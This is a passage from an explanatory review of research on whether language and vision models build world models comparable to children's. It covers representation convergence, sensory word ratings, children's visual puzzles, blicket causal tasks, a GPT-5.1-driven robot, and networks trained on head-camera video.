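Probes can detect only what a researcher thought to label. Another approach is to compare a text model with an image model and check whether they organise the same things in the same way. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that models trained on different kinds of data converge on the same representation of reality as they become more capable. If they are right, a language model's lack of sight would matter less to the kind of world model it can build.

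To measure this, researchers take pictures with captions, give the captions to a language model and the pictures to an image model, and compare the activations. The two sets of numbers have nothing in common item by item, so the comparison uses relations between items. A local measure asks whether the same items are neighbours in both models:

overlap = average over items i of |Nₜ(i) ∩ Nᵥ(i)| / k

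where Nₜ(i) is the set of the k captions closest to caption i in the text model, and Nᵥ(i) is the set of the k pictures closest to picture i in the image model. If the caption about a teacup is closest to those about a mug and a saucer, and the teacup picture is closest to the pictures of the mug and a bowl, the overlap for k = 2 is one half. With 1,024 pairs and k = 10, two unrelated models would share about 1% of neighbours by chance. A global measure instead compares the similarities among all the items at once, including how far the teacup is from the horse.

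*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the uncorrected global measure of similarity between models rises with model size. The trend disappears after calibration, which corrects for similarity that comes from the size of the networks rather than from what they represent. Agreement about neighbours remained after the correction. The paper concludes that models converge on which things are close to each other, but not on the overall layout.

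In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the wrong distinction. They separated which items are related from exactly how far apart they are. After calibration, larger models agreed more about which items are related, both among nearby items and across the whole collection. They agreed much less about distances, and that agreement improved less with size.

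*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) describes a similar split between coarse and fine structure. Text and image models matched almost as closely on broad classes as two models of the same kind do, but less closely on the order of items within a class. Among recent language models, those with better scores on reasoning tests no longer matched image models more closely. The paper also points out that the usual test assumes one caption for each picture, although a caption such as "a cup on a table" fits many pictures and a picture can have many captions.

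All three papers leave room for a weaker version of the original claim. Text contains enough information for a model to group things much as an image model does. The model misses finer details that people seldom write down, such as which of two cups looks more like a third. Similarly, Llama-2 mostly puts countries in the right place but orders the towns within them poorly. Image models are only a rough stand-in for a child, though, because they learned from pictures and not from handling the cups.

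### Real places and invented ones

Probes and edits can show that a model holds a fact and uses it, but not how the fact is connected to the thing it is about. Karkada and colleagues describe a text-only model's colour wheel as a form of perceptual grounding, but the wheel only arranges colours relative to one another, and nothing in it ties a point to the colour of blood. With the map, the researchers tied the activations to the Earth by training the probe on thousands of true latitudes and longitudes.

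Invented places make the gap easier to see. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2012 study in which Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh reported that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth. A probe might therefore recover a fairly accurate map of Middle-earth from a language model, and an edit might show that the model uses the map to answer questions about journeys there. Both results would look like the results for France. On Mollo and Millière's account the two maps differ, because the map of France goes back through many writers to people who had been there, and would have been different if Lyon were somewhere else. Floridi and colleagues would reply that only those writers had contact with France. Settling this disagreement requires examining where the text came from and deciding what kind of history is enough, and the activations contain no record of either.

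## Language models and people given the same tasks

Researchers need access to a model's activations to read facts from them, and companies rarely give outsiders that access for their best models. But anyone can ask such a model the questions that psychologists ask people and compare the answers. This shows whether the model can answer the questions people can, but it shows much less about how it produces its answers, because very different processes can produce the same answer.

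### Rating words by the senses

Psychologists often ask people to rate words on numerical scales, such as how pleasant "holiday" is or how strongly they experience "sponge" through touch. For *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) gave these scales to two OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 was trained only on text, while GPT-4 was also trained on images. Each model rated 4,442 words four times, following the same instructions people had received.

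The ratings covered 18 dimensions. Seven came from the Glasgow Norms, including how pleasant or exciting a word is, how large the thing it names is, and how easily people can imagine it. The other 11, from the Lancaster Norms, covered how much people experience something through each of six senses (the usual five plus interoception, the sense of the body's internal state, as in hunger) and through actions with each of five parts of the body. For each dimension, Xu and colleagues ranked the words by people's average ratings and by the model's, and measured how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

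| Agreement with people's ratings | GPT-3.5 (text only) | GPT-4 (text and images) |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | above 0.90 | above 0.90 |
| Ease of imagining | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experience through sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Action with foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Median of the 7 Glasgow dimensions | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Median of the 11 sensory and motor dimensions | 0.35 | 0.57 |

GPT-3.5 had evidently learned a lot from text about what people like and much less about which senses and limbs they use. But people also disagree with one another. On touch, sight, taste, interoception and use of the hands, a single run of GPT-4 agreed with an individual person about as well as two people agreed with each other. It agreed less well on hearing, smell and the other four parts of the body, and GPT-3.5 agreed less well on all 11 senses and body parts.

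Xu and colleagues suspected that images explained GPT-4's improvement. If so, GPT-4 should have gained most on dimensions closely related to sight. The results fit this prediction, with a correlation of 0.77 across the 18 dimensions between how visual a dimension was and how much GPT-4 gained on it. The correlation was weaker when the researchers measured closeness to a non-visual dimension instead.

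This is suggestive, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways that OpenAI hadn't disclosed. The jump from 0.26 to 0.91 on ease of imagining is so large that GPT-4 may simply have interpreted the scale better. Researchers had also published both sets of human ratings by 2020, so the ratings may have been in the models' training data. GPT-3.5's low scores suggest that it wasn't reproducing them, but it's harder to tell whether GPT-4 was.

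The study later appeared in a journal as *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025). According to Hong Kong Polytechnic University, where some of the researchers work, the published version also compared Google's Gemini, which was trained on images, with its text-only predecessor PaLM. Again, the models trained on images agreed better with people, and agreement was worst on the motor dimensions. This second pair makes the pattern more credible, but Gemini and PaLM differ in much more than whether they were trained on images.

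People using the scale rate how much they themselves experience something through touch. A model has no such experience to report, so its rating is in effect a prediction of what people would say. A good score therefore shows knowledge about human experience, like the knowledge blind people have about sight, but doesn't show whether the model has anything like the experience itself.

### Adding images to a text model

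A better way to find out what images contribute is to test a text-only model before and after training it further on images. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 30 models, including several such before-and-after pairs. They wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions about sight, hearing, touch, taste and smell. One question is whether a persimmon, a banana, a pear or a pineapple has the roughest skin. Another is whether a person's elbows are higher or lower than their hips when they stand with their hands behind their back.

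All the questions are in words, so a model can answer them without interpreting a picture. The test shows whether training on pictures adds to a model's knowledge of the physical world.

| Text-only model | Score before image training | Score after image training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, 7 billion parameters | 38.25% | 41.64% | 3.39 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 42.96% | 45.64% | 2.68 |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | 49.36% | 51.00% | 1.64 |
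| Qwen2, 72 billion | 62.32% | 63.89% | 1.57 |

The average gain was 2.32 percentage points. With 1,400 questions, chance could easily move a score by a point or two, and the extra training may have helped in ways unrelated to images. The larger text-only Qwen2 model, ten times the size of the smaller one, scored almost 13 points higher, so size mattered far more than images on these questions. The best model, the multimodal Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69.04%, compared with 86.00% for people. Claude may have had a small advantage because Yang and colleagues used it to suggest candidate questions, which people then filtered and revised.

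The models did worst on questions about sight. A small text-only Llama model scored 38% on sight and 71% on the other senses, while people scored 85% and 88%. A non-visual question such as "Which fruit has the roughest skin?" can be answered with a fact that people write down, but many of the visual questions require working something out, such as which way the opening of a "7" faces after someone turns it 45 degrees anticlockwise. The models' low visual scores may therefore reflect trouble with rotating and arranging things more than ignorance of how they look.

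Yang and colleagues also tested whether the models' internal representations placed a sensory word such as "small" closer to its synonym "little" than to its opposite "big". BERT, an early text-only model, had the best overall score at 72%, and the vision models built on text models again showed no clear advantage. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, did best on the visual words, at 75%. But this test is a poor measure of a model's knowledge. "Small" and "big" fit into many of the same sentences, so training a network to predict words is likely to give them similar representations, even if the network reliably distinguishes a small cup from a big one.

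The matched pairs are better evidence than the comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, and they suggest that adding images to a finished language model teaches it little that it can use when answering in words. They don't show that models can learn little from images in general, because these models learned from pictures only after they had learned from text, the reverse of the order in which Pezzulo and colleagues say children learn. The two studies also measured different abilities, and a model can get better at predicting which words people call visual without getting better at working out where someone's elbows are.

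### What comes to mind

Models' answers also depend on whether the question specifies what to consider. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models on abstract words such as "justice", which refer to nothing we can see or touch. People tend to connect such words to experience. For "art", they might think of a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert.

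In the main experiment, the models listed four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. A smaller language model then sorted the answers into four groups: sensory and motor experience, emotions and internal states, social matters, and verbal associations. The researchers also sorted some of the answers by hand, which made almost no difference to the results.

The models gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer emotions and internal states. They produced about as many sensory and motor properties as people overall, but often for different words. To measure this, for each category of answers, Chlapanis and colleagues computed the correlation across all the nouns between the category's share of people's answers and its share of a model's. Averaged over the four categories, the best model's correlation was about 0.37, while two groups of people would reach about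 0.97. A second experiment, with 236 abstract words and different categories, gave 0.33 for the models and 0.91 for people.

The human figures are a high standard because they come from comparing averages over many people, whereas ten runs of one model are more like one person answering ten times. In the first experiment, people also responded to German words, while the models responded to English translations. But noise can't be the main explanation, since models from different companies agreed much more with one another than with people, so they share a way of answering that differs from people's. Larger models were no closer to people.

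The gap shrank when the researchers asked direct questions. The same 21 models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, including how strongly each noun relates to emotion or touch. The best correlation was about 0.76, compared with roughly 0.89 for people, and larger models did better. The leading models in the study, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, are multimodal, so these scores can't be attributed to text alone.

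Chlapanis and colleagues then examined Google's open Gemma models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activations into many separate features. Some features tracked how social or how sensory a word is, and strengthening them made the models list more properties of that kind. So the models have this information and can use it, but without this strengthening they don't include it as people do. Similarly, the blind participants could name the colours of fruit but ignored colour when sorting it.

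Part of the difference may come from how the models interpret the task. Chatbots learn in training to give informative answers, so they may respond to "justice" with "a system of fairness" rather than "the knot in my stomach when someone cheats". Free listing is therefore good evidence that models and people respond differently, but weaker evidence that their concepts differ.

### Picture puzzles that children can do

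Word ratings come from adults who have spent decades reading as well as looking and touching. Two benchmarks from January 2026 compare models with children on puzzles that require careful looking but little language or general knowledge. All the models in both benchmarks are multimodal.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 388 puzzles of 22 types for *Baby Vision*. In one, three winding lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to coloured bins, and the test-taker has to match each item to its bin. Others involve finding the piece that fills a gap, counting stacked blocks or picking the view from another side. Despite the title, no baby could attempt most of these puzzles. The researchers drew on textbooks for children under 12 and on standard tests of visual development.

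For *KidVis*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 questions for each of ten tasks, including reading a clock, tracing a path, assembling a jigsaw and counting body parts in pictures of oddly built animals.

| Test | Who took it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BabyVision, 388 puzzles | 16 adults | 94.1 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 49.7 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 34.4 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 |
| KidVis, 500 questions | 3 children aged 6 to 7 | 95.32 |
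| | GPT-5 | 67.33 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.51 |
| | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 38.58 |

The BabyVision rows don't include children because the children took a shorter test. Chen and colleagues gave 20 of the puzzles to 80 children at one school, 20 each at ages three, six, ten and twelve. Most of the leading models scored below the average three-year-old on these puzzles. Only Gemini 3 Pro Preview consistently scored above the three-year-olds, and it was about 20 percentage points, or four puzzles, behind the six-year-olds.

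The KidVis figure for children comes from only three of them, too few to establish what is typical at that age. But most six-year-olds can trace a path and see how many legs a cat has, so a larger group of children would probably still have beaten the models of the time by a wide margin.

The models' scores varied greatly by type of puzzle. On BabyVision's block-counting puzzles, adults scored 100% and the best model 20.5%. On mazes, adults scored 95% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 30%. In KidVis, GPT-5 scored 82 on visual-memory tasks but 48 on line-following tasks, on which the children scored about 96. When shown a picture of a cat with five legs, models often answered that it had four. Their general knowledge clearly overrode the picture, and some of that knowledge surely came from text.

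Chen and colleagues read the block-counting failures as a sign that the models lack stable representations of scenes, including object permanence. This goes too far, because a model could miscount the blocks and still predict that a hidden box will stop a screen. Counting the blocks requires working out from a drawing which ones must be hidden behind or beneath the visible ones, whereas Baillargeon's infants, who were too young to count, only had to remember a box.

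### The part of the model that sees

A system that can't follow a line may fail for reasons unrelated to what it learned from text, so the failure doesn't show that it lacks a child's model of the physical world. *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, which has three separable parts. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, an interface converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model does the reasoning. The language model can't recover anything the encoder discards, however good its knowledge of space.

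Many encoders start by cutting the picture into square patches. A thin line that crosses 20 patches reaches the language model as 20 descriptions, each a rough record of one patch. If two lines cross inside a patch and the description doesn't preserve which is which, the language model has to guess. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is why line-following was the models' weakest skill. A person who couldn't see a maze and had to solve it from someone else's description of each patch might also do badly.

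Chen and colleagues argue instead that the models lose detail when they translate shapes into words. They print examples in which Gemini describes jigsaw pieces as having "shoulders" and "necks" and then picks the wrong piece. But Gemini would produce the same sort of reasoning if its encoder had already blurred the outlines. The researchers also tested image generators, which could draw their answers on the picture instead of putting them into words. The best got 18.3% right, and none solved any mazes. These scores aren't directly comparable with those of the other models, but they suggest that having to answer in words wasn't the only obstacle.

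Neither team changed the encoder while keeping the language model the same, or gave the language model an exact written description of the puzzle. Either test would help locate the fault. Among Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models, the KidVis score rose from 34 to 39 as the language model grew from 4 billion to 8 billion parameters, then fell to 36 at 30 billion. This hints that the encoder is the bottleneck, because enlarging the language model wouldn't then be expected to help much.

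Failures of this kind can also disappear quickly. Kadambi and colleagues describe point-light displays, in which a few dots mark the joints of a human figure. People easily recognise the figure, but Gemini 2.0 did not, even when the researchers exaggerated the limbs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better, although rotating the display slightly could still confuse it. One model mistook a rotated figure for a constellation.

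BabyVision scores have since risen a lot. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, a page describing a later model from Moonshot AI, gives scores from 81.2 to 90.5 for five models, including 85.7 for Kimi K3. The adults scored 94.1. NVIDIA lists the Kimi K3 figure among results reported by a partner, so it isn't an independent measurement.

The models could write and run Python programs when they earned these scores. A program can enlarge part of a picture, measure an angle or follow a line pixel by pixel, all of which make up for a weak encoder. On ZeroBench, another set of visual puzzles, Moonshot's page lists scores of 23 and 41 for Kimi K3, apparently without and with tools. So some of the improvement on BabyVision probably comes from the programs. Some may also come from training on such puzzles, because they are public and Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 similar ones for that purpose.

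The January results therefore no longer describe what multimodal systems can do. But the new scores don't show that the systems see as children do. A three-year-old follows a line with her eyes or a finger, without needing to write a program. The children also took only 20 of the 388 puzzles, so a score on the full set can't be matched to an age.

### Blickets in words

A language model can do blicket puzzles without vision, because text can describe which blocks are on the machine and whether it starts. The model then has to identify which blocks are blickets. In newer versions, it can also choose what to test, as a child does when playing.

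*Failing to Falsify* (2026) uses a version with two possible rules. Under the OR rule, any blicket starts the machine. Under the AND rule, the machine starts only when all the blickets are on it. The puzzle is harder than it looks because the test-taker doesn't know which rule applies.

Suppose there are three blocks, and at least one is a blicket. If only one is, the two rules are equivalent, so there are three possible machines. There are four ways to have two or more blickets, and each could follow either rule, which gives eight more machines. The table shows what happens if A and B are the blickets and the rule is AND.

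| Test | Result | Machines still possible |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 11 |
| A alone | Nothing | 7 |
| B alone | Nothing | 5 |
| C alone | Nothing | 4 |
| A and B together | Machine starts | 1 |

Someone who assumes that one blicket is enough might stop after the third test and decide that none of the blocks is a blicket. To solve the puzzle, they have to doubt that assumption as well as their guesses about the blocks. *Failing to Falsify* found that models with less confirmation bias, the habit of testing only what fits one's current guess, solved the task more often, whether or not they were models that reason at length before answering.

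The most recent study of this kind, *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), compares language models with adults, not children. It uses a "nexiom detector", a new variant designed to minimize how much participants' prior knowledge helps them. The adults could test any combination of objects and decided for themselves when they had enough evidence to name both the causes and the rule. The design also let the researchers compare people who chose their own tests with people who only watched.

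Adults are an imperfect stand-in for children here, because a model that did as well as adults could still be reasoning less flexibly than a four-year-old. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* notes that children sometimes do better than adults at learning abstract causal structure, such as AND and OR rules. Adults have years of experience with switches and buttons that work one at a time, and may need more evidence before considering other rules. A model trained on what adults write could easily pick up the same expectation.

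The evidence closest to a comparison with children is less favourable to the models. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a set of tests called BabyReasoningBench, which includes blicket puzzles. Smaller language models improved with size but were still far from flexible in revising their hypotheses. This is weak evidence about the largest models. The paper also cites a 2024 study in which models did much worse on causal questions that were newer than their training data, so some apparent causal reasoning may be recall.

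Recall is a particular worry with blicket tasks because psychologists have been writing about them since 2000, and a large model has probably read many of their papers, while a child in the laboratory has never heard the word. A new name such as "nexiom" helps, though a model could still recognise the set-up. The written version also spares the model some of the child's work, such as noticing which block is which and remembering the earlier trials. Success on it would show that a model can reason about causes from a clear record, which a child has to make for herself.

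### A language model driving a robot

If a model represents how things are arranged and how actions change them, it should be able to use that information to control a body. *Embodied GPT-5.1* (Spinelli and Martins, 2026) tested this with OpenAI's multimodal model GPT-5.1 and a small two-wheeled robot with a front camera.

At each step, the robot sent the model a picture. The model wrote a short explanation and chose one command, either to go forward or backward for some number of seconds or to turn by some number of degrees. The robot carried out the command and took another picture, which the model received along with all the earlier pictures and explanations. A run ended when the model reported that the mission was complete.

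The first mission was to find a toy penguin and touch it. The model did this in four of five runs. In the fifth, the robot got stuck against a table leg, which it couldn't detect because it had no sense of touch. The second mission was to knock the penguin over. The model succeeded in two runs, found the penguin but didn't topple it in one, and failed to find it in two.

Details from two of the runs are more informative than the totals. In one, the penguin was slightly to the robot's left and passed out of view as the robot drove forward. The model concluded that the penguin must now be further to the left and turned the robot that way. In another, after hitting the penguin, the model backed the robot away to check whether the toy had fallen, saw that it hadn't, and hit it again. Both involve predicting how an action will change the camera's view, which is part of what Pezzulo and colleagues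 mean by a world model.

The first of these runs later went wrong. The penguin left the picture again, the model turned too little to find it, and a different toy penguin appeared in the distance on the right. The model moved towards that one, although it had just inferred that the target was on the left. It may have lost track of the target, or it may have mistaken the second penguin for the target because it had not detected the second one in earlier, blurrier pictures.

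The model's explanations also didn't always match its driving. In one run it turned the robot ten degrees to approach the penguin "straight on", then drove forward with the penguin still to one side. Because of this, it often reached its target in a spiral. A model can state a sensible plan and carry it out poorly, so its explanations are limited evidence of what guided its choices.

Each mission was run only five times, and four successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 28% and 99%. Spinelli and Martins also had no comparison, such as a simple program that turns towards the toy penguin whenever it is visible and otherwise keeps turning. Such a program might touch the penguin just as often without any model of the room. Knocking the penguin over and checking the result would be harder to explain that way, but the model did this fully in only two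 runs.

Spinelli and Martins say that the model had no training related to having a body, and they present their result as a challenge to the view that intelligence needs one. They rely on what OpenAI has published about the training, which is that the model learned from text and images. Those images probably include many taken by people moving through rooms. The experiment shows that a model without a body can make some use of one at the first attempt, but it can't show how much of that ability came from text.

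Kadambi and colleagues would add that controlling a robot is only half of embodiment. They argue that an animal's body also has internal states to keep in balance, such as temperature and hunger, which shape what the animal attends to and why it acts. GPT-5.1 had no equivalent of these states and no reason of its own to want the penguin. They propose building such states into AI systems, but it is untested whether this would improve a model's understanding of cups and floors.

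Engineers had already used language models in robots. Spinelli and Martins describe PaLM-SayCan, in which a language model plans the steps of a task and separate controllers carry them out, and PaLM-E, which takes in camera images as well as instructions. In systems like PaLM-SayCan, the language model has learned from text what to do, such as fetching a sponge after a spill, but it still relies on the controllers to grip the sponge.

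A separate question is whether pretraining on text helps a robot learn such skills. Researchers could test this by comparing two copies of the same network, one pretrained on text and the other starting from random numbers, after the same practice with the same robot. If the pretrained copy learned faster, text might have given it something useful for action, much as Karpathy suggested when he compared pretraining to evolution. It might also have learned faster only because it understood the instructions. Researchers could check by giving both copies a task with no instructions, such as keeping a cup upright on a moving tray. The effect of text is harder to isolate in most working systems, because their networks train on images as well as text before they control a robot.

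## Models trained on what a child sees and hears

A language model and a child learn in different ways and from different data, so either difference could explain a gap between them. Researchers can separate the two by keeping the training method and changing the data. They record what a child sees and hears with a small head-mounted camera, then train a network on the recordings instead of web text. If the network learns something that text-only models lack, then learning by prediction doesn't prevent a model from learning it. A failure is harder to interpret, because the recordings leave out touch, the feeling of moving, and most of the child's day.

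"Prediction" covers several tasks here. A few of these networks predict the next token, while others predict hidden parts of a video or pick the sentence that goes with a picture. All of them are self-supervised.

### One child's words

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a network on 61 hours of head-camera video from one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The footage came from the *SAYCam* dataset and yielded 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly things adults said to the child.

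One half of the network turns a frame into a list of numbers, and the other half turns an utterance into a list of the same length. Training makes the two lists similar when the frame and the utterance occurred together, and dissimilar when they didn't. For frame vᵢ and its utterance uᵢ, the usual penalty for this kind of training is

−log [ exp(s(vᵢ, uᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(vᵢ, uⱼ)/τ) ]

where s measures similarity, the sum runs over a batch of utterances, and τ sets how strongly small differences count. This has the same form as the penalty in next-token prediction, except that the network has to pick the right utterance from a batch instead of the right token from a vocabulary. If people keep saying "ball" when a ball is in view, the numbers for the word and for the sight of a ball grow alike.

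Vong and colleagues borrowed their test from research on infants. The network receives a word and four pictures and has to choose the matching picture. On 22 words, with frames from the child's own recordings, it was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When the researchers shuffled the training utterances so they no longer matched the frames, the score fell to 26.7%. CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, scored 66.7%.

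That comparison makes the smaller network look better than it is, because the test pictures showed the same surroundings as its training video. On 64 words tested with pictures of single objects against a white background, it scored 34.7% and CLIP scored 99.4%. The smaller network beat chance on 58 of the words but got more than half the trials right on only 16. It also had trouble with "hand" and "toy", which name things that look different from one moment to the next, and did better with "car" and "crib". A child can also feel and move her own hands, which gives her other ways to learn the word "hand".

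Harnad thought a learner needed a modest number of words tied to perception before it could learn the rest by reading. The network learned a small number of such words from what one child saw and heard, without built-in rules about what words can mean. But the recordings cover only about 1% of the child's waking hours, so the score doesn't show what a network could learn from all of those hours.

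### Other children, other pictures

Vong and Lake (2026) point out in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* that one child's experience may be unusual. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of network on a much larger dataset, BabyView, which has 863 hours of head-camera video from about 30 children. One kind matches pictures with utterances, much as CLIP does. The other captions a picture one token at a time, so it does next-token prediction with the picture as extra input.

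For comparison, the researchers trained the same network designs on similar amounts of other material. They then gave each network about 3,700 questions on nouns, adjectives and grammar that used only words from its own training data. Random guessing would get 50% right.

| Training data | Match between language and pictures (0 to 1) | Matching network | Captioning network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView, children's head cameras | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
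| Ego4D, adults' wearable cameras | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

Lin and colleagues got the second column by using CLIP to rate how well each picture matched its own utterance and how well it matched a random one. A score near 0 means the two sets of ratings are similar. The speech around a child evidently seldom describes what is in front of the camera, since someone may be asking about lunch while the child looks at the carpet.

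Lin and colleagues think this weak match is why the networks failed, and they tested this by giving some of the photographs the wrong captions. The matching network's score fell from 66.5% to 61.2% when three-quarters of the captions were wrong, and to chance when all of them were. The match therefore matters, but the network still learned more from photographs with mostly wrong captions than from the children's recordings. Either far less than a quarter of what children hear describes what they see, or blurred frames and repetitive scenes also limit what the networks learn.

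These results fit with those of Vong and colleagues better than they first appear to. On a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100, the single-child network scored 49 on familiar scenes and 13 on new pictures. The matching network trained on BabyView scored about 7 on nouns and adjectives. In both studies, the networks connected words with how particular things looked, and little of this carried over to unfamiliar pictures.

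Infants learn what words mean from the same sort of input. Lin and colleagues suggest that infants do this by following a speaker's gaze and pointing, connecting words with things they saw a moment ago, and learning from the effects of their own actions, but did not test which of these matters. Their results show that a current language-model design learns almost nothing about word meaning from a few hundred hours of what a child sees and hears. The data alone therefore can't explain the difference between such models and children.

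### Child-sized amounts of text

Researchers have tried the same restriction on text alone. The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, is for language models trained on roughly as much text as a child might encounter. Lin and colleagues included a smaller experiment of this kind, training two older designs, GPT-2 and BERT, from scratch on the transcribed speech in BabyView. GPT-2 predicts the next token, while BERT fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. The tests measure whether a network scores a correct sentence higher than an incorrect one.

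| Network trained on BabyView speech | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, transcripts only | 61.7% | 55.8% |
| GPT-2, after further training with pictures | 55.9% | 53.2% |
| BERT, transcripts only | 72.9% | 71.8% |
| BERT, after further training with pictures | 71.8% | 71.0% |

Chance is again 50%. At the earlier estimate of 2,000 words an hour, the recordings contain under two million words, about a twentieth of what a four-year-old has heard. Next-token prediction on this speech produced some grammar and very little meaning. BERT learned considerably more from the same transcripts, so the small amount of text doesn't fully explain the poor result.

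Training with pictures made both networks slightly worse. GPT-2 also got worse with captioned photographs, where words and pictures match well, so the children's recordings can't be the only cause. Learning to handle pictures may partly overwrite what a network has learned about language. Yang and colleagues likewise found little gain from adding images to finished language models. Seeing things while hearing about them may help children a great deal, but these training methods don't reproduce the benefit.

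### Infant physics tests for video networks

Infants know something about solid objects before they know many words, so a network might also learn physics from video without language. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, using V-JEPA, a network from Meta. LeCun, a co-author, has long argued for this type of design.

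During training, V-JEPA receives a video with large parts hidden and predicts its own internal representation of those parts rather than their pixels. This avoids LeCun's earlier problem of having to assign a probability to every possible next frame. The representation can leave out details that no one could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will flutter.

Garrido and colleagues then borrowed the logic of looking-time experiments. They gave the network pairs of videos that differ only in whether something impossible happens. In one, for instance, a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out. The network takes in the first few frames, predicts its representation of the following ones, and compares this with what it computes when they arrive:

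surprise = | predicted representation − actual representation |

A network passes a pair of videos if its surprise is greater for the impossible one. V-JEPA passed 98% of pairs in the IntPhys benchmark, 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel. Guessing would pass 50% on average. These are best-case figures, because the researchers used the amount of earlier video that gave each network its highest score.

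Two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did barely better than untrained networks. Garrido and colleagues couldn't measure surprise in models that only output text, so they asked the models which video was impossible. That task is harder than reacting with surprise, and both models date from 2024. The result is fair evidence that training on a great deal of text didn't teach these two models to spot a vanishing ball, but they may have failed because of their image encoders as much as a lack of knowledge.

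V-JEPA also needed surprisingly little footage. A version trained on 128 hours of instructional video passed more than 70% of the time on every property in IntPhys, although training repeated that footage many times, for the equivalent of 30 years of video. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a learner doesn't need innate knowledge of objects to acquire these expectations. That seems right for networks, but it doesn't show how infants acquire them, and newly hatched chicks seem to have some already.

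The network's strengths also differ from those of Spelke's four-month-olds, who expected objects to be solid but not to fall. V-JEPA clearly outperformed untrained networks on continuity, on objects' need for support, and on gravity in one of two benchmarks, but not on solidity or collisions. The tests vary in difficulty, so we should be cautious about this comparison. Still, if infants learned about objects purely by watching, as V-JEPA does, we might expect them to have similar trouble with solidity. Garrido and colleagues acknowledge that a learner may need to handle objects to understand how they interact.

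In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA on all 472 hours of SAYCam, a set of videos from cameras worn by three children. They tested it on IntPhys2, a newer benchmark with moving cameras and realistic shadows. People get 96% of the benchmark's pairs right, and the network got 50%, which is chance.

On the same benchmark, a larger V-JEPA network trained on over 1.7 million hours of video scored 52%, and the 128-hour network from the earlier study scored 54%. Because all the networks did poorly, their scores can't show whether a child's view is better or worse to learn from. They do suggest that the 98% score on IntPhys depended partly on simple scenes. Su and colleagues propose that networks may also need information about the learner's own movements, which is plausible, but none of the networks they compared had any.

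### Filling in the second frame

Aw, Kotar and colleagues got much better results from children's recordings by changing what the network has to predict (*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, 2026). "Zero-shot" means that the network does each task without training on examples of that task.

The training data are pairs of frames between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds apart. A program cuts each frame into 1,024 square patches. The network receives the whole first frame and a random 10% of the patches in the second, and predicts the rest of the second frame. Training minimizes the average squared difference between the predicted pixels and the real ones.

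If a hand slides a cup to the left between the two frames, the first frame shows what the cup looks like, and a few patches of the second show that part of its handle is now further left. To fill in the rest of the second frame, the network has to predict that the whole cup moved with the handle and the table stayed still. The patches show almost nothing of the cup's appearance, so the network learns to take appearance from the first frame and movement from the patches.

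Aw and colleagues then find out what the network has learned by changing its input slightly and comparing the new prediction with the old one.

To track motion, they add a white dot to a point on the cup in the first frame, then run the network with and without the dot. The point has moved to the place where the two predictions differ most.

For depth, they do the same with two pictures that a pair of side-by-side cameras took at the same instant. Near things shift more between the two views than distant ones, according to

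shift = f × b / Z

where Z is the depth, b is the distance between the cameras and f depends on their lenses. The point with the smaller shift is further away.

To identify an object, they move a patch of the cup to a new place in the second frame and keep the corners of the picture unchanged to indicate that the camera hasn't moved. Whatever moves with the patch in the network's prediction counts as part of the same object. They repeat this in eight directions and combine the results.

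The network was trained in two sizes on 868 hours of BabyView recordings from 34 children. That is about 5% of the time LeCun estimates a four-year-old has been awake.

| Task | 170 million parameters | 1 billion parameters | Best comparison system trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a point from one frame to another | 61.6% | 65.0% | 62.5% |
| Judging which of two points is further away | 94.2% | 89.3% | 100% |
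| Outlining an object (overlap with the true outline, out of 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Like the network, the comparison systems received two frames for motion and two views for depth. The two depth scores come from 103 pictures, so the gap between the network's two sizes is five pictures. The depth result is impressive because the children wore a single camera, so the network never had two simultaneous views of a scene in training. What it had learned about matching points between frames carried over to judging depth from two views.

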